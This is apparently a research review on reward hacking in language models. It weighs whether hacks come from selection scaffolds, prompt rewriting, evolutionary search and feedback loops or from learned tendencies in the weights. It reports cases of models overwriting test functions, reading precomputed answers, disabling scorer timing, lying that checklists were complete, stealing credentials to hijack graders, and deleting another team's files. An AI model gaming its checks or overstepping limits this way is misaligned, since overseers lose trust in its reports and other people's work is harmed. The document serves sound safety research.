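If selection causes the decline, weakening it should help even when the model stays the same. The simplest way is to cap N, the number of draws. Gui and colleagues chose caps using half of their data and tested them on the other half. On the six combinations with bad top scores, the caps improved correctness by 9.2 points compared with using all 32 draws. The average gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.85 points, because most needed no cap.

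Soft selection relies less on the highest score. The scaffold returns one of the N outputs at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and when λ is very large, soft selection is the same as best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of draws around a chosen average.

The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting for each method. For soft selection, it looks for the value of λ at which a higher score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the outputs the scaffold returns. In one experiment, the researchers made the evaluator wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. When a reward model consistently disagreed with the true reward, the best setting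 was λ = 0, which picks a response at random.

HedgeTune needs the true reward for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a slower and more accurate judge. A developer without those rewards can't use it to find the threshold. Soft selection can also be hard to tune. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, no single setting worked best for every error. Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when the object positions were noisy.

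### Code that rewrites prompts

Best-of-N starts afresh with each request, but some scaffolds use scores to make lasting changes. In a common design, one language model revises another's prompt, and the scaffold tests each revision and keeps those that score well. Wahi compares this with training and selection in a framework paper, and argues that all three can exploit the same flaw in an evaluator but differ in what persists and what a developer can control.

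| Method | What changes | What persists | Ways to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | A new set of weights, which is hard to interpret | Penalties for moving far from the original model; stopping early |
| Selection | Which output the scaffold returns | The selection rule and the evaluator | Sample caps; soft selection |
| Prompt rewriting | Instructions, examples or memory | Readable text that applies to later inputs | Limits on edits; tests of the resulting behaviour |

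Wahi doesn't rank the methods by risk, and a numerical example shows why. One of its five possible outputs has a true reward of only 0.1 and appears 0.5% of the time, but gets the highest score. Best-of-N first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as N grows. A restricted set of changes, which stands in for small prompt edits, ends with an average of 0.60 because it can't produce only the rare output. But if the evaluator instead overrates the most common output, the same restricted changes end with an average of 0.04. Limiting edits therefore protects against some scoring errors and not others. The example involves no language model, so it doesn't show which errors are common in practice.

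The real cases come from Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). One is the prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the system's precision at identifying defects. The revised prompt told the system to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords the judge rewarded, so the model that wrote the explanations was only following instructions. However, a language model drafted the revision and may have picked up on what the judge rewarded, so this case doesn't show that code can hack a reward on its own.

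Another case in the report is better evidence. Wahi's team was trying to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The model rewriting the judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge produced text that the scaffold couldn't read, so the scaffold silently recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. Since a constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the scaffold promoted the broken prompt. A person discovered the problem later. The placeholder looks more like a careless abbreviation than a plan to exploit the error handling. The hack didn't require a plan, because the scaffold kept any change that reduced the measured error.

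The report also describes a labelling bug that marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. These are one developer's observations from single runs, and we can't estimate from them how often such failures happen.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. They used GPT-4.1 both to answer harmful requests and to rewrite its own system prompt, and changed only the score that guided the rewriting. With one helpfulness score, the system became slightly safer. With two other scores, which took less account of harmlessness, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by up to 16 and 18 percentage points. They ran each condition once, but the difference suggests that the evaluator can determine whether the same model's revisions make a prompt safer or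 less safe.

These methods can also reinforce each other. A revised prompt may make an exploit more common, and the selection step may then select outputs that use it. If a developer later trains the model on those outputs, the exploit that began in the scaffold becomes part of the model's weights.

### Code that breeds programs

Evolutionary program search keeps an archive of programs and looks for better ones by repeatedly editing them. The scaffold picks a high-scoring program from the archive as a parent and prompts a language model to edit it. The evaluator scores the new version, which enters the archive if it is good enough and can then become a parent.

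*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which such a search exploited its evaluator. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token, and this store can take up more memory than the model. The researchers wanted a program that would decide which results to discard. The evaluator discarded whatever results the program marked for removal, then measured how well the model answered questions about the text.

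After 1,073 rounds of one search, the best program scored 90.7, close to the best method the researchers had found elsewhere. By round 1,264, a new program had replaced it, scoring 95.6, the same as with no compression. The language model had deleted five characters from the line that limited the program to its top choices, so the program kept everything. The evaluator never checked how much the program kept. The search discarded the earlier program, which had kept only its top choices.

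It is hard to tell whether the model was trying to raise the score. Comments in the file marked that part of the code as protected, but the search software didn't enforce them, and Poudel and colleagues report that the software's default instructions didn't mention them. The model also ran without a reasoning step, so it left no written plan to examine. Leaving out those characters is an easy mistake, and it had appeared in two of four earlier runs. Once the mistake had produced the top score, the search would favour it whether or not the model had intended it. When the researchers restored the missing characters in the two earlier programs, their scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0 on a full test.

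A hack does more damage here than in best-of-N because it can become a parent of later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single high-scoring hack can dominate parent selection and spread through the whole population. It proposes having a separate agent inspect each program that passes evaluation and barring any suspected hack from becoming a parent. Poudel and colleagues instead changed the evaluator to reject programs that keep too much.

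Evolutionary search doesn't always lead to hacking, because selection can amplify an exploit only if the model writes one. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs and found no program that read files outside its own directory or reconstructed the hidden test cases, although 120 error messages had revealed where the evaluator was stored. Two runs used error messages to send back extra information, but it contained no hidden test data.

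### Does selection only return what the model already produces?

One could object that the model may be responsible for the hack and the code merely reveals it, because the model wrote every output that best-of-N returns.

The premise is true, but by the same reasoning, selection would deserve no credit for raising the success rate from 50% to 93.8% in the earlier example. As Wahi notes, a language model normally gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, so in that sense it already produces every correct answer as well as every exploit. Users care how often the system returns an exploit, and selection can raise that rate from 0.1% to 63%.

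The model's own tendencies do matter, as the objection says. When an exploit is rare, the chance of returning it depends almost entirely on the number of drafts, N, multiplied by the exploit's frequency in single drafts. Training that makes the exploit ten times rarer therefore has the same effect as sampling a tenth as many drafts. Neither factor is the sole cause in general, but we can still ask what changed in a particular case. In the experiments on maths answers and saved robot movements, only the evaluator or the number of candidates changed.

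The objection is weaker when a search builds on its best earlier attempts. For example, an exploit might require three separate edits, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. If the edits are independent, the model would make all three at once only about once in a billion attempts. A search that keeps each edit as soon as it appears would need about 3,000 attempts on average.

This works only if each edit raises the score by itself. Poudel and colleagues also ran 500 rounds of search from a very different starting program. The best result scored 6.2, far below the 45 needed to pass the first stage. This kind of search can't easily reach a higher-scoring program when the steps toward it don't raise the score.

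Other exploits are hard to explain as accidents that the code happened to keep. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacks are a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for that type. The paper attributes the ingenuity of such hacks to the language model that writes the edits. Deleting a few characters could easily be a slip, but redefining length takes several pieces of code that work together, so the model probably contributed more than random variation.

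## What is the evidence that the network itself has learned to go after the score?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's weights and find hacking where there was almost none before. They show that a network can learn to hack, but not exactly what it has learned, because several different tendencies would produce the same hack, such as a lookup table.

The network might have a score goal, meaning that it works out what the evaluator rewards and does whatever it expects to score well. It might instead have a habit, in which some feature of the task, such as a list of expected outputs, triggers a hack that training happened to reward, without the network considering the score. Or it might misjudge what the user wants, since a developer who asks a model to make the tests pass could conceivably want only that.

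To tell these apart, the developer needs cases where they lead to different behaviour. Announcing that tables score zero, as in the earlier example, separates a score goal from a habit. To test for a wrong guess about what she wants, she can leave the evaluator alone but say plainly that she doesn't want a table. A model that had guessed wrong should then stop producing tables, while one with a score goal should carry on as long as it still expects the table to pass.

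### Training a small model to hack

An open environment built on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, shows the effect of training most clearly. Researchers gave the model programming problems and checked each answer by calling a function named run_tests(). The environment had a deliberate flaw that let any run_tests() in the model's answer replace the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the flaw.

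Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, about 79% of its answers to new problems were wrong but passed the test function the model had written for itself. When the researchers trained it on the same problems without the flaw, the rate stayed near zero. The model saw no scores while it answered the new problems, and no code picked among its answers, so neither feedback nor selection at runtime can explain the rise.

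The model's behavior looks more like a habit than pursuit of the score. In another 14% of answers, the model replaced the test function even though its program was correct. A model pursuing the score might do this in case its program was wrong, but a habit is the simpler explanation. The researchers also used a perfect detector to exclude every successful hack from training. Attempts to replace the function still became more common, probably because the model earned the reward for a correct program whether or not it also faked the test.

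A wrong guess is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one run, the prompt explained the test function in more detail, and the model still learned to replace it, although in only about 21% of answers.

### Permitting hacks during training

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning suggests that training a network on hacks can also teach it other kinds of misbehavior. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to game its reward, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Models that learned to trick their reward systems could also start to deceive and sabotage. Because the researchers supplied hints, the study doesn't show how readily a model would find such hacks by itself.

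When the training prompt strictly forbade hacking, sabotage and lying became more likely. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that telling the model hacking was acceptable almost completely removed the blatant misalignment, and that Anthropic already uses this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

A likely explanation is that training reinforces more than the code of the hack. If the prompt forbids hacking, a model that hacks is rewarded for disobeying an instruction, and the disobedience may carry over to other tasks. The same code gets the same reward when the prompt permits hacking, but involves no disobedience. If this explanation is right, two models could hack equally often but have learned quite different tendencies, so we can't tell from the hack rate alone which one a network has.

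Inoculation prompting isn't a dependable way to stop the hacking itself. In the Qwen3 4B environment, some runs with a permissive prompt ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned to hack almost completely. The most protective prompt did the most harm to the model's coding. In separate work on the method, Anthropic reports that it can be hard to choose an effective prompt in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

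### A model that hacks when there is a grader

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find out more directly what large-scale training on hackable tasks produces. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), they report training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible proxy for what a real training run might have produced if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent and detect hacking.

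The researchers then put Hacker-Opus in simulations of recent security incidents. In one, based on an incident that Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and attempted to hijack the grader. In another, the instructions ruled out targets outside the evaluation, but Hacker-Opus attacked outside infrastructure even after describing it as real. The starting checkpoint, which had not been trained on hacks, never made an unauthorised attack.

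This is better evidence than the Qwen3 4B results that a model has learned to pursue the score. Hacker-Opus used many different methods to reach the same end, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. A wrong guess is a poor explanation, because the instructions had ruled out outside targets. The behaviour could still be a very general habit triggered by anything that resembles a grader. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change what the grader rewards and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

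Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or an interest in reward beyond the current episode. The 2025 study did report sabotage, but the two experiments differ in their starting models and training environments, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Hacker-Opus's apparent alignment without a clear grader also makes it harder to place the optimizer in the network, because a scaffold largely determines whether the model can see a grader. The same weights could therefore hack in one scaffold and behave well in another.

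The researchers tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. They deliberately trained Hacker-Opus on flawed environments, so its behaviour shows what such training can do to a network but doesn't show what any released model has learned.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

If the tendency to hack is in the weights, different models should hack at different rates on the same tasks. Two recent benchmarks report very large differences, but they count different things.

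CheatBench comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), it has ten task categories in areas such as mathematics, programming and professional work, and each task contains a planted shortcut to a ready-made answer. The instructions don't expressly forbid using it. In September 2026, models tried to cheat in between 48.2% of cases (OpenAI's Astra) and 81.5% (xAI's Grok 4.6). The October figures in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

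CheatBench apparently ran the models in different scaffolds. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Astra as running in Codex, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. Differences between these models could therefore come partly from their scaffolds. The September and October figures also don't seem comparable. In September, every model, including Muse Spark 1.3, had a rate of at least 48.2%, but in October Muse Spark 1.3 had a rate of 39%. The model's version number is the same, so CAIS may have changed the tasks, the scaffold or the way it calculates the score.

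The other benchmark is part of the Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December by Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that funds its own public evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as hacking if it interferes with the scorer, oversteps a limit on what it may do, or meets a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

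Fakti.bg gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences would be strong evidence about the weights if every model ran in the same scaffold, but Gray Swan's announcement doesn't establish that they did.

The two rates for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% and 4.1%, don't conflict. CheatBench counts attempts to use a planted answer that nobody has forbidden, while Gray Swan's test also covers actions that damage other people's work. A model could easily use a planted answer more often than it deletes someone's files.

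The models' rankings may be more informative than their rates. Grok models have high rates on both benchmarks, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the highest rates in Grok 4, using eight other coding and non-coding settings. The Grok versions differ, but high rates across three sets of tasks suggest that something about xAI's training contributes to them.

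A single cheating rate for each model also hides a lot of variation between tasks. Infobae reports that Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. This difference is hard to explain if the model simply pursues the score, because it should then use an easy shortcut wherever it finds one. A habit tied to certain kinds of task would explain the difference, and so would a wrong guess about what was allowed. Someone writing a report normally uses whatever relevant files are available, whereas using a stored solution to win a game is more obviously cheating.

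At least one CheatBench run is hard to explain as a wrong guess. A Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then read the file. But the seven failures were in its context, so they may have contributed to its decision along with the weights.

### What happened when models could see the scorer

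METR's June 2025 report concerns older models, but it describes the hacks in more detail than the benchmark reports do. One task asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring code's running functions for the correct answer, which had already been calculated there, and returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with code that reported success every time.

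o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. METR therefore treats the hacks as evidence of what the model learned in training, where similar behaviour presumably did earn rewards.

o3's hack rate depended heavily on the task. It hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task suites, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that seeing the scoring code made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea, but RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the two suites may use different scaffolds. Even if the visible code was responsible, the result could come from a habit that scoring code triggers or from a score goal, since a model with that goal can plan around a scorer it can read.

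Another example looks more like a habit. In a task involving programming-contest questions, agents often wrote code to read the answers, although the task didn't contain any. METR counted this as hacking because reward hacking in training might have instilled it, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. A model whose goal was the score might also do this if it wrongly believed the answers were there.

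METR also asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten attempts. Agents in *BAITBENCH* likewise name the shortcut they take. On some other METR tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. A model's answer afterwards may also differ from what led it to hack. MIRI cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some models may therefore be guessing wrong about what the user wants, or justifying something they would have done anyway.

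The people who tried METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had hacked in the way the models did. This suggests that the instructions didn't invite hacking, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

### How much instructions help

A clear instruction should stop hacking that comes from a wrong guess, but instructions had almost no effect on o3 in a test by METR. METR tried four additions to the prompt on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack, before any score had come back. Most runs still contained such a plan when the prompt told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR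 acknowledges that the model may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

These results cover one model and one task, and other experiments have found that wording matters more. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, reports that their behavior was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a much larger test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench author, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively.

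The strictest prompt included a threat of a failing result, which would have given a model that was after the score a reason to stop cheating too. The prompt's effect therefore doesn't show that most of the cheating came from wrong guesses about the rules. A cleaner experiment would forbid cheating while making it clear that the evaluator couldn't detect it.

Kouremetis found that the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. If models looked for another way to cheat once the prompt ruled out web searches, that would suggest they were pursuing a goal, because a habit of searching the web wouldn't lead to a different method. But the shift could also mean only that the instructions reduced web searches more than they reduced probing. Four models cheated more often under a stricter prompt, but some of these increases may be chance,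 because with 23 runs per model and prompt, one extra case raises the rate by more than four percentage points.

Some models also break explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which five OpenAI and Anthropic models took shortcuts, including some that the instructions prohibited. A wrong guess can't easily explain those cases, unless the model misread or lost track of the rule.

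### A test that separates the explanations

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment to test whether a model follows its beliefs about the grader. Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable because the model may not believe it, so the researchers trained models on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treated a claim about the grader as true.

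They made two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, they reversed both preferences. They then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

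Here f is the use of comprehensions, ¬f is the use of for-loops, G is the grader's preference and D is the other authority's. Suppose the other authority is the user. A model that always follows the grader writes comprehensions 100% of the time in the first copy and 0% in the second, so its gap is 100 points. A model that always tries to do what the user wants has a gap of −100, even if it is often wrong about what that is. A model that always writes for-loops out of habit has a gap of zero, because the documents don't affect its choice.

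Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. Training therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular. A fixed habit or a wrong guess about the user can't explain that change.

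The pattern also appeared in an evaluation of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool and then couldn't complete the task without it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, this training raised the grader gap from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that, in Redwood's judgement, had learned hacking less thoroughly. The initial 33-point gap in gpt-oss-120b suggests that the model already responded somewhat to graders before anyone deliberately trained it to hack.

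The same group also describes a checkpoint from late in training that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in its context described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The user's request was clear, so this wasn't a wrong guess about what the user wanted, and it is hard to see how a habit from earlier tasks would produce it. But this is only one example, and the context described the grader to the model.

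These results are the strongest evidence so far that training can give a network something like a score goal, but they don't show that most runtime hacks come from one. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about rewards. Their definition also covers models that please the grader to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* provides evidence of a more flexible process, from preliminary experiments in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer. It describes the models' hacking as cost-benefit analysis. If the hacking does vary with its drawbacks and benefits, a fixed habit can't explain it, but the models' goal could be to win the game rather than to please a grader.

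For the lookup-table compiler, an experimenter could run the contrastive test with the hack in place of the coding style. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward stored answers while users want working programs, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies wrote tables equally often, habit would explain the tables better than pursuit of the score, even in a model that follows the grader's preferences about loops.

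## When does hacking need the model and the feedback together?

A model can answer honestly on its first attempt and hack on its fifth with the same weights, because by then its context contains four earlier attempts and their scores. This kind of hacking needs both a model that revises its work in response to scores and a loop that returns them.

### How the two parts combine

If the code in a loop only runs the visible tests and calls the model again, it can't select a hack from several candidates as best-of-N does. It only supplies a score and a record of earlier attempts, which the model uses to write the next one. The model would write the same range of programs on every turn if it ignored that record, and it would have nothing to guide its revisions if the feedback were uninformative.

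Let h_t be the probability that the model hacks on attempt t, given that it hasn't hacked yet. The chance of at least one hack in T attempts is

1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T)

Without feedback, every attempt starts from the same context, so the probability of hacking, h_t, stays at h_1. If h_1 is 0.1%, ten attempts include at least one hack about 1% of the time. If each low score instead doubles the probability of hacking on the next attempt, ten attempts include at least one hack about 72% of the time, even though h_1 is the same. More attempts make a hack more likely in both cases, so to measure the effect of feedback, a researcher has to compare the loop with an equal number of independent attempts.

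### An essay writer and its judge

Two experiments from 2024 measured this kind of hacking in models that are now old. Jane Pan and colleagues studied self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its output in response to feedback from a language model, often a copy of itself. They had GPT-3.5 play both author and judge, with a different system prompt for each role, and started from 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it.

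To measure the true reward, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 as an offline judge, with the same instructions but no access to the earlier rounds. Its scores never reached the author.

The judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rounds, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so a general bias in GPT-3.5 toward its own prose can't explain the gap.

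The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the divergence was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more history than either did in the one-round condition. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

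It isn't clear that the author was exploiting the judge. If the rewritten essays had exploited a general weakness in how GPT-3.5 reads, the offline judge should have overrated them too. The judge in the loop may have raised its scores because its context showed the author following its advice. In that case the judge's scoring drifted, and the author needn't have found any exploit. A researcher could check this by putting the original essay at the end of a long history and having the judge score it again, since a high score would mean that the history was responsible.

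The evidence also comes from only 23 essays per condition, so a small but real gap could easily fail to reach significance. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, where human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later.

"Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement" (Jane Pan et al., 2024) distinguishes its result from that of "Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" (Alexander Pan et al., 2024). In the latter, a loop that rewrote tweets to be more engaging also made them more toxic, a side effect on a second objective. In the former's essay experiment, the judge and the human raters were scoring the same thing.

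### Honest reports that earn a low score

The other experiment measured how often a model games a task with and without a feedback loop. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) adapted a task in which a user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist has been done before a costly training run. Some items are unfinished. The model gets a reward of 1 if it reports that the checklist is complete and −1 otherwise. The user says he'll check later that the model didn't lie.

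After a low score, the scaffold showed the model its reward, prompted it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with everything so far in its context. GPT-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,240 single attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. Among the other models tested (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), the highest rate with reflection was 97%. In single attempts, GPT-4o gamed the task 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%.

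Extra attempts alone can't explain these increases. GPT-4o-mini produced no hacks in 10,240 attempts, so we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.03%. Even at that rate, 512 runs of ten independent attempts would contain only one or two hacks on average, compared with about ten if 2% of runs contained a hack. A model with o1-mini's single-attempt rate would need roughly 320 independent attempts for a 97% chance of gaming the task. McKee-Reid and colleagues used runs of only five or ten attempts in a related set of experiments.

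However, the model could only score well on these tasks by gaming them, as the researchers acknowledge. If it gets −1 for reporting that a checklist is incomplete, it can only try reporting that it is complete. Real tasks usually have an honest way to score well, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how often feedback leads to hacking in ordinary use. The scaffold also both showed the model its reward and told it to improve, and the comparison with single attempts can't separate their effects. A run with the same instruction but a hidden or shuffled reward would show whether the score mattered.

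Reflection never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to the most serious hack on the list, rewriting the code that computed the reward. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from the easier tasks and tested it without any loop. When the training examples came from runs with reflection, the models from two of three training runs rewrote their reward code, though very rarely. None of the models trained on single attempts did so, but two of those three training runs stopped early for lack of examples. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model can find a hack through a loop, and that training can then store the hack in the weights so the model no longer needs the loop.

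### Wrong test results

The swapped-test experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to ordinary programming, because an honest solution exists and the model often writes it first. The model can change only its own program. A correct program fails both swapped tests, so the loop keeps returning evidence against it.

On 184 problems, GPT-5's first programs were correct 82.4% of the time. It then revised them using feedback from tests, some of which were wrong. Its accuracy fell to 71.4% after one round of feedback, rose to 79.7% after two, and kept alternating until it was 78.1% after eight. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's tendency to satisfy whichever test it saw last. A program rewritten to pass a wrong test usually fails a valid one, and GPT-5 undoes the change when it sees that failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered less often, and its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 51.2% over the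 eight rounds. When all the tests were valid, Claude's accuracy improved over the rounds.

In one problem, a wrong expected answer led the model to change the rules its program followed. A shopper can steal items from his own trolley while the checkout assistant is busy scanning others, and the program has to find the least he can pay. In one test, scanning takes no time, so he can't steal anything and must pay the full 111, which the model's program correctly returned. When the expected answer was swapped to 0, the model rewrote its program so that the shopper could skip the checkout altogether. The new program contains no stored answer, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for an honest attempt.

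The study also included versions of Qwen3 8B trained on examples with or without wrong test results. Each version ran with valid tests and with swapped ones. The table shows the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt and after eight rounds of feedback.

| Training of the model | Valid tests | Two wrong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without wrong test results | 46.6% → 56.9% | 47.0% → 41.4% |
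| With wrong test results | 47.9% → 58.5% | 47.7% → 50.5% |

Accuracy fell only when the ordinary model received wrong test results. Either correcting the tests or retraining the model prevented the fall on its own. The wrong tests made a difference of 15.9 percentage points to the ordinary model and 7.7 to the retrained one, so the amount of damage attributed to the feedback depends on which model is used for the comparison. The valid-test results cover 250 problems and the others only 184, but this probably matters little because the first-attempt figures are so close.

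The table also makes it harder to describe the problem as a hacking tendency in the weights. The ordinary model gained about ten points from valid tests because it relies on test results, and it lost accuracy with wrong tests for the same reason. Training it to rely on them less slightly lowered its final score on a separate benchmark with valid tests, to 37.4% from the ordinary model's 38.0%. Chen and colleagues think the retrained model had become less likely to act on feedback.

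Counting hacks by turn can be misleading in such a loop. The researchers counted 879 hacking turns for GPT-5 and 698 for Claude, even though GPT-5 stayed more accurate. GPT-5's hacking turns came from 30 problems, on which it kept switching back and forth, while Claude's came from 57.

### Hacking across several games

An agent's context can also carry a hack from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text games with access to a simulated file system containing planted shortcuts, such as a file with the answer or a copy of the game's source code with an exploitable bug. The researchers knew where every shortcut was, so a simple program could record each use without a human or a language model judging it.

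In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle per run, with a few guesses in each game to find a five-letter word. Everything from earlier games stayed in the context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 20 runs. They often won and lost several games before first opening the answer file. After a model had opened the file once, it almost always opened it again in later games, which is why Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

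The probability of hacking must have risen during the runs, because differences between runs can't fully explain this pattern. If each run had its own fixed probability of hacking in any game, the runs that first hacked late would mostly be those with a low probability, and they would rarely hack again. Instead, late first hacks were common and repeats were nearly certain.

The rise might come from the memory of a reward or from knowing where the answer file is, since the context contains both. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the file was to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run when the system prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. For those two models, knowing the location seems to have been enough, without any earlier success. An experimenter could test the other models by moving the file after each game.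 If they went looking for it again, they would be repeating a strategy and not just returning to a known place. Gemini seems to do this in one reasoning trace, where it notes that a decrypted file helped in the previous game and considers whether the same approach will work in the new one.

Hack rates also rose with difficulty for most models and games. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder by adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. The experience of failing may not fully explain the increase in hacking, because the models could often see in advance that a game was hard. In one published trace, a model reads the source code, notes that it has only two guesses, and finds the answer file before making any guess.

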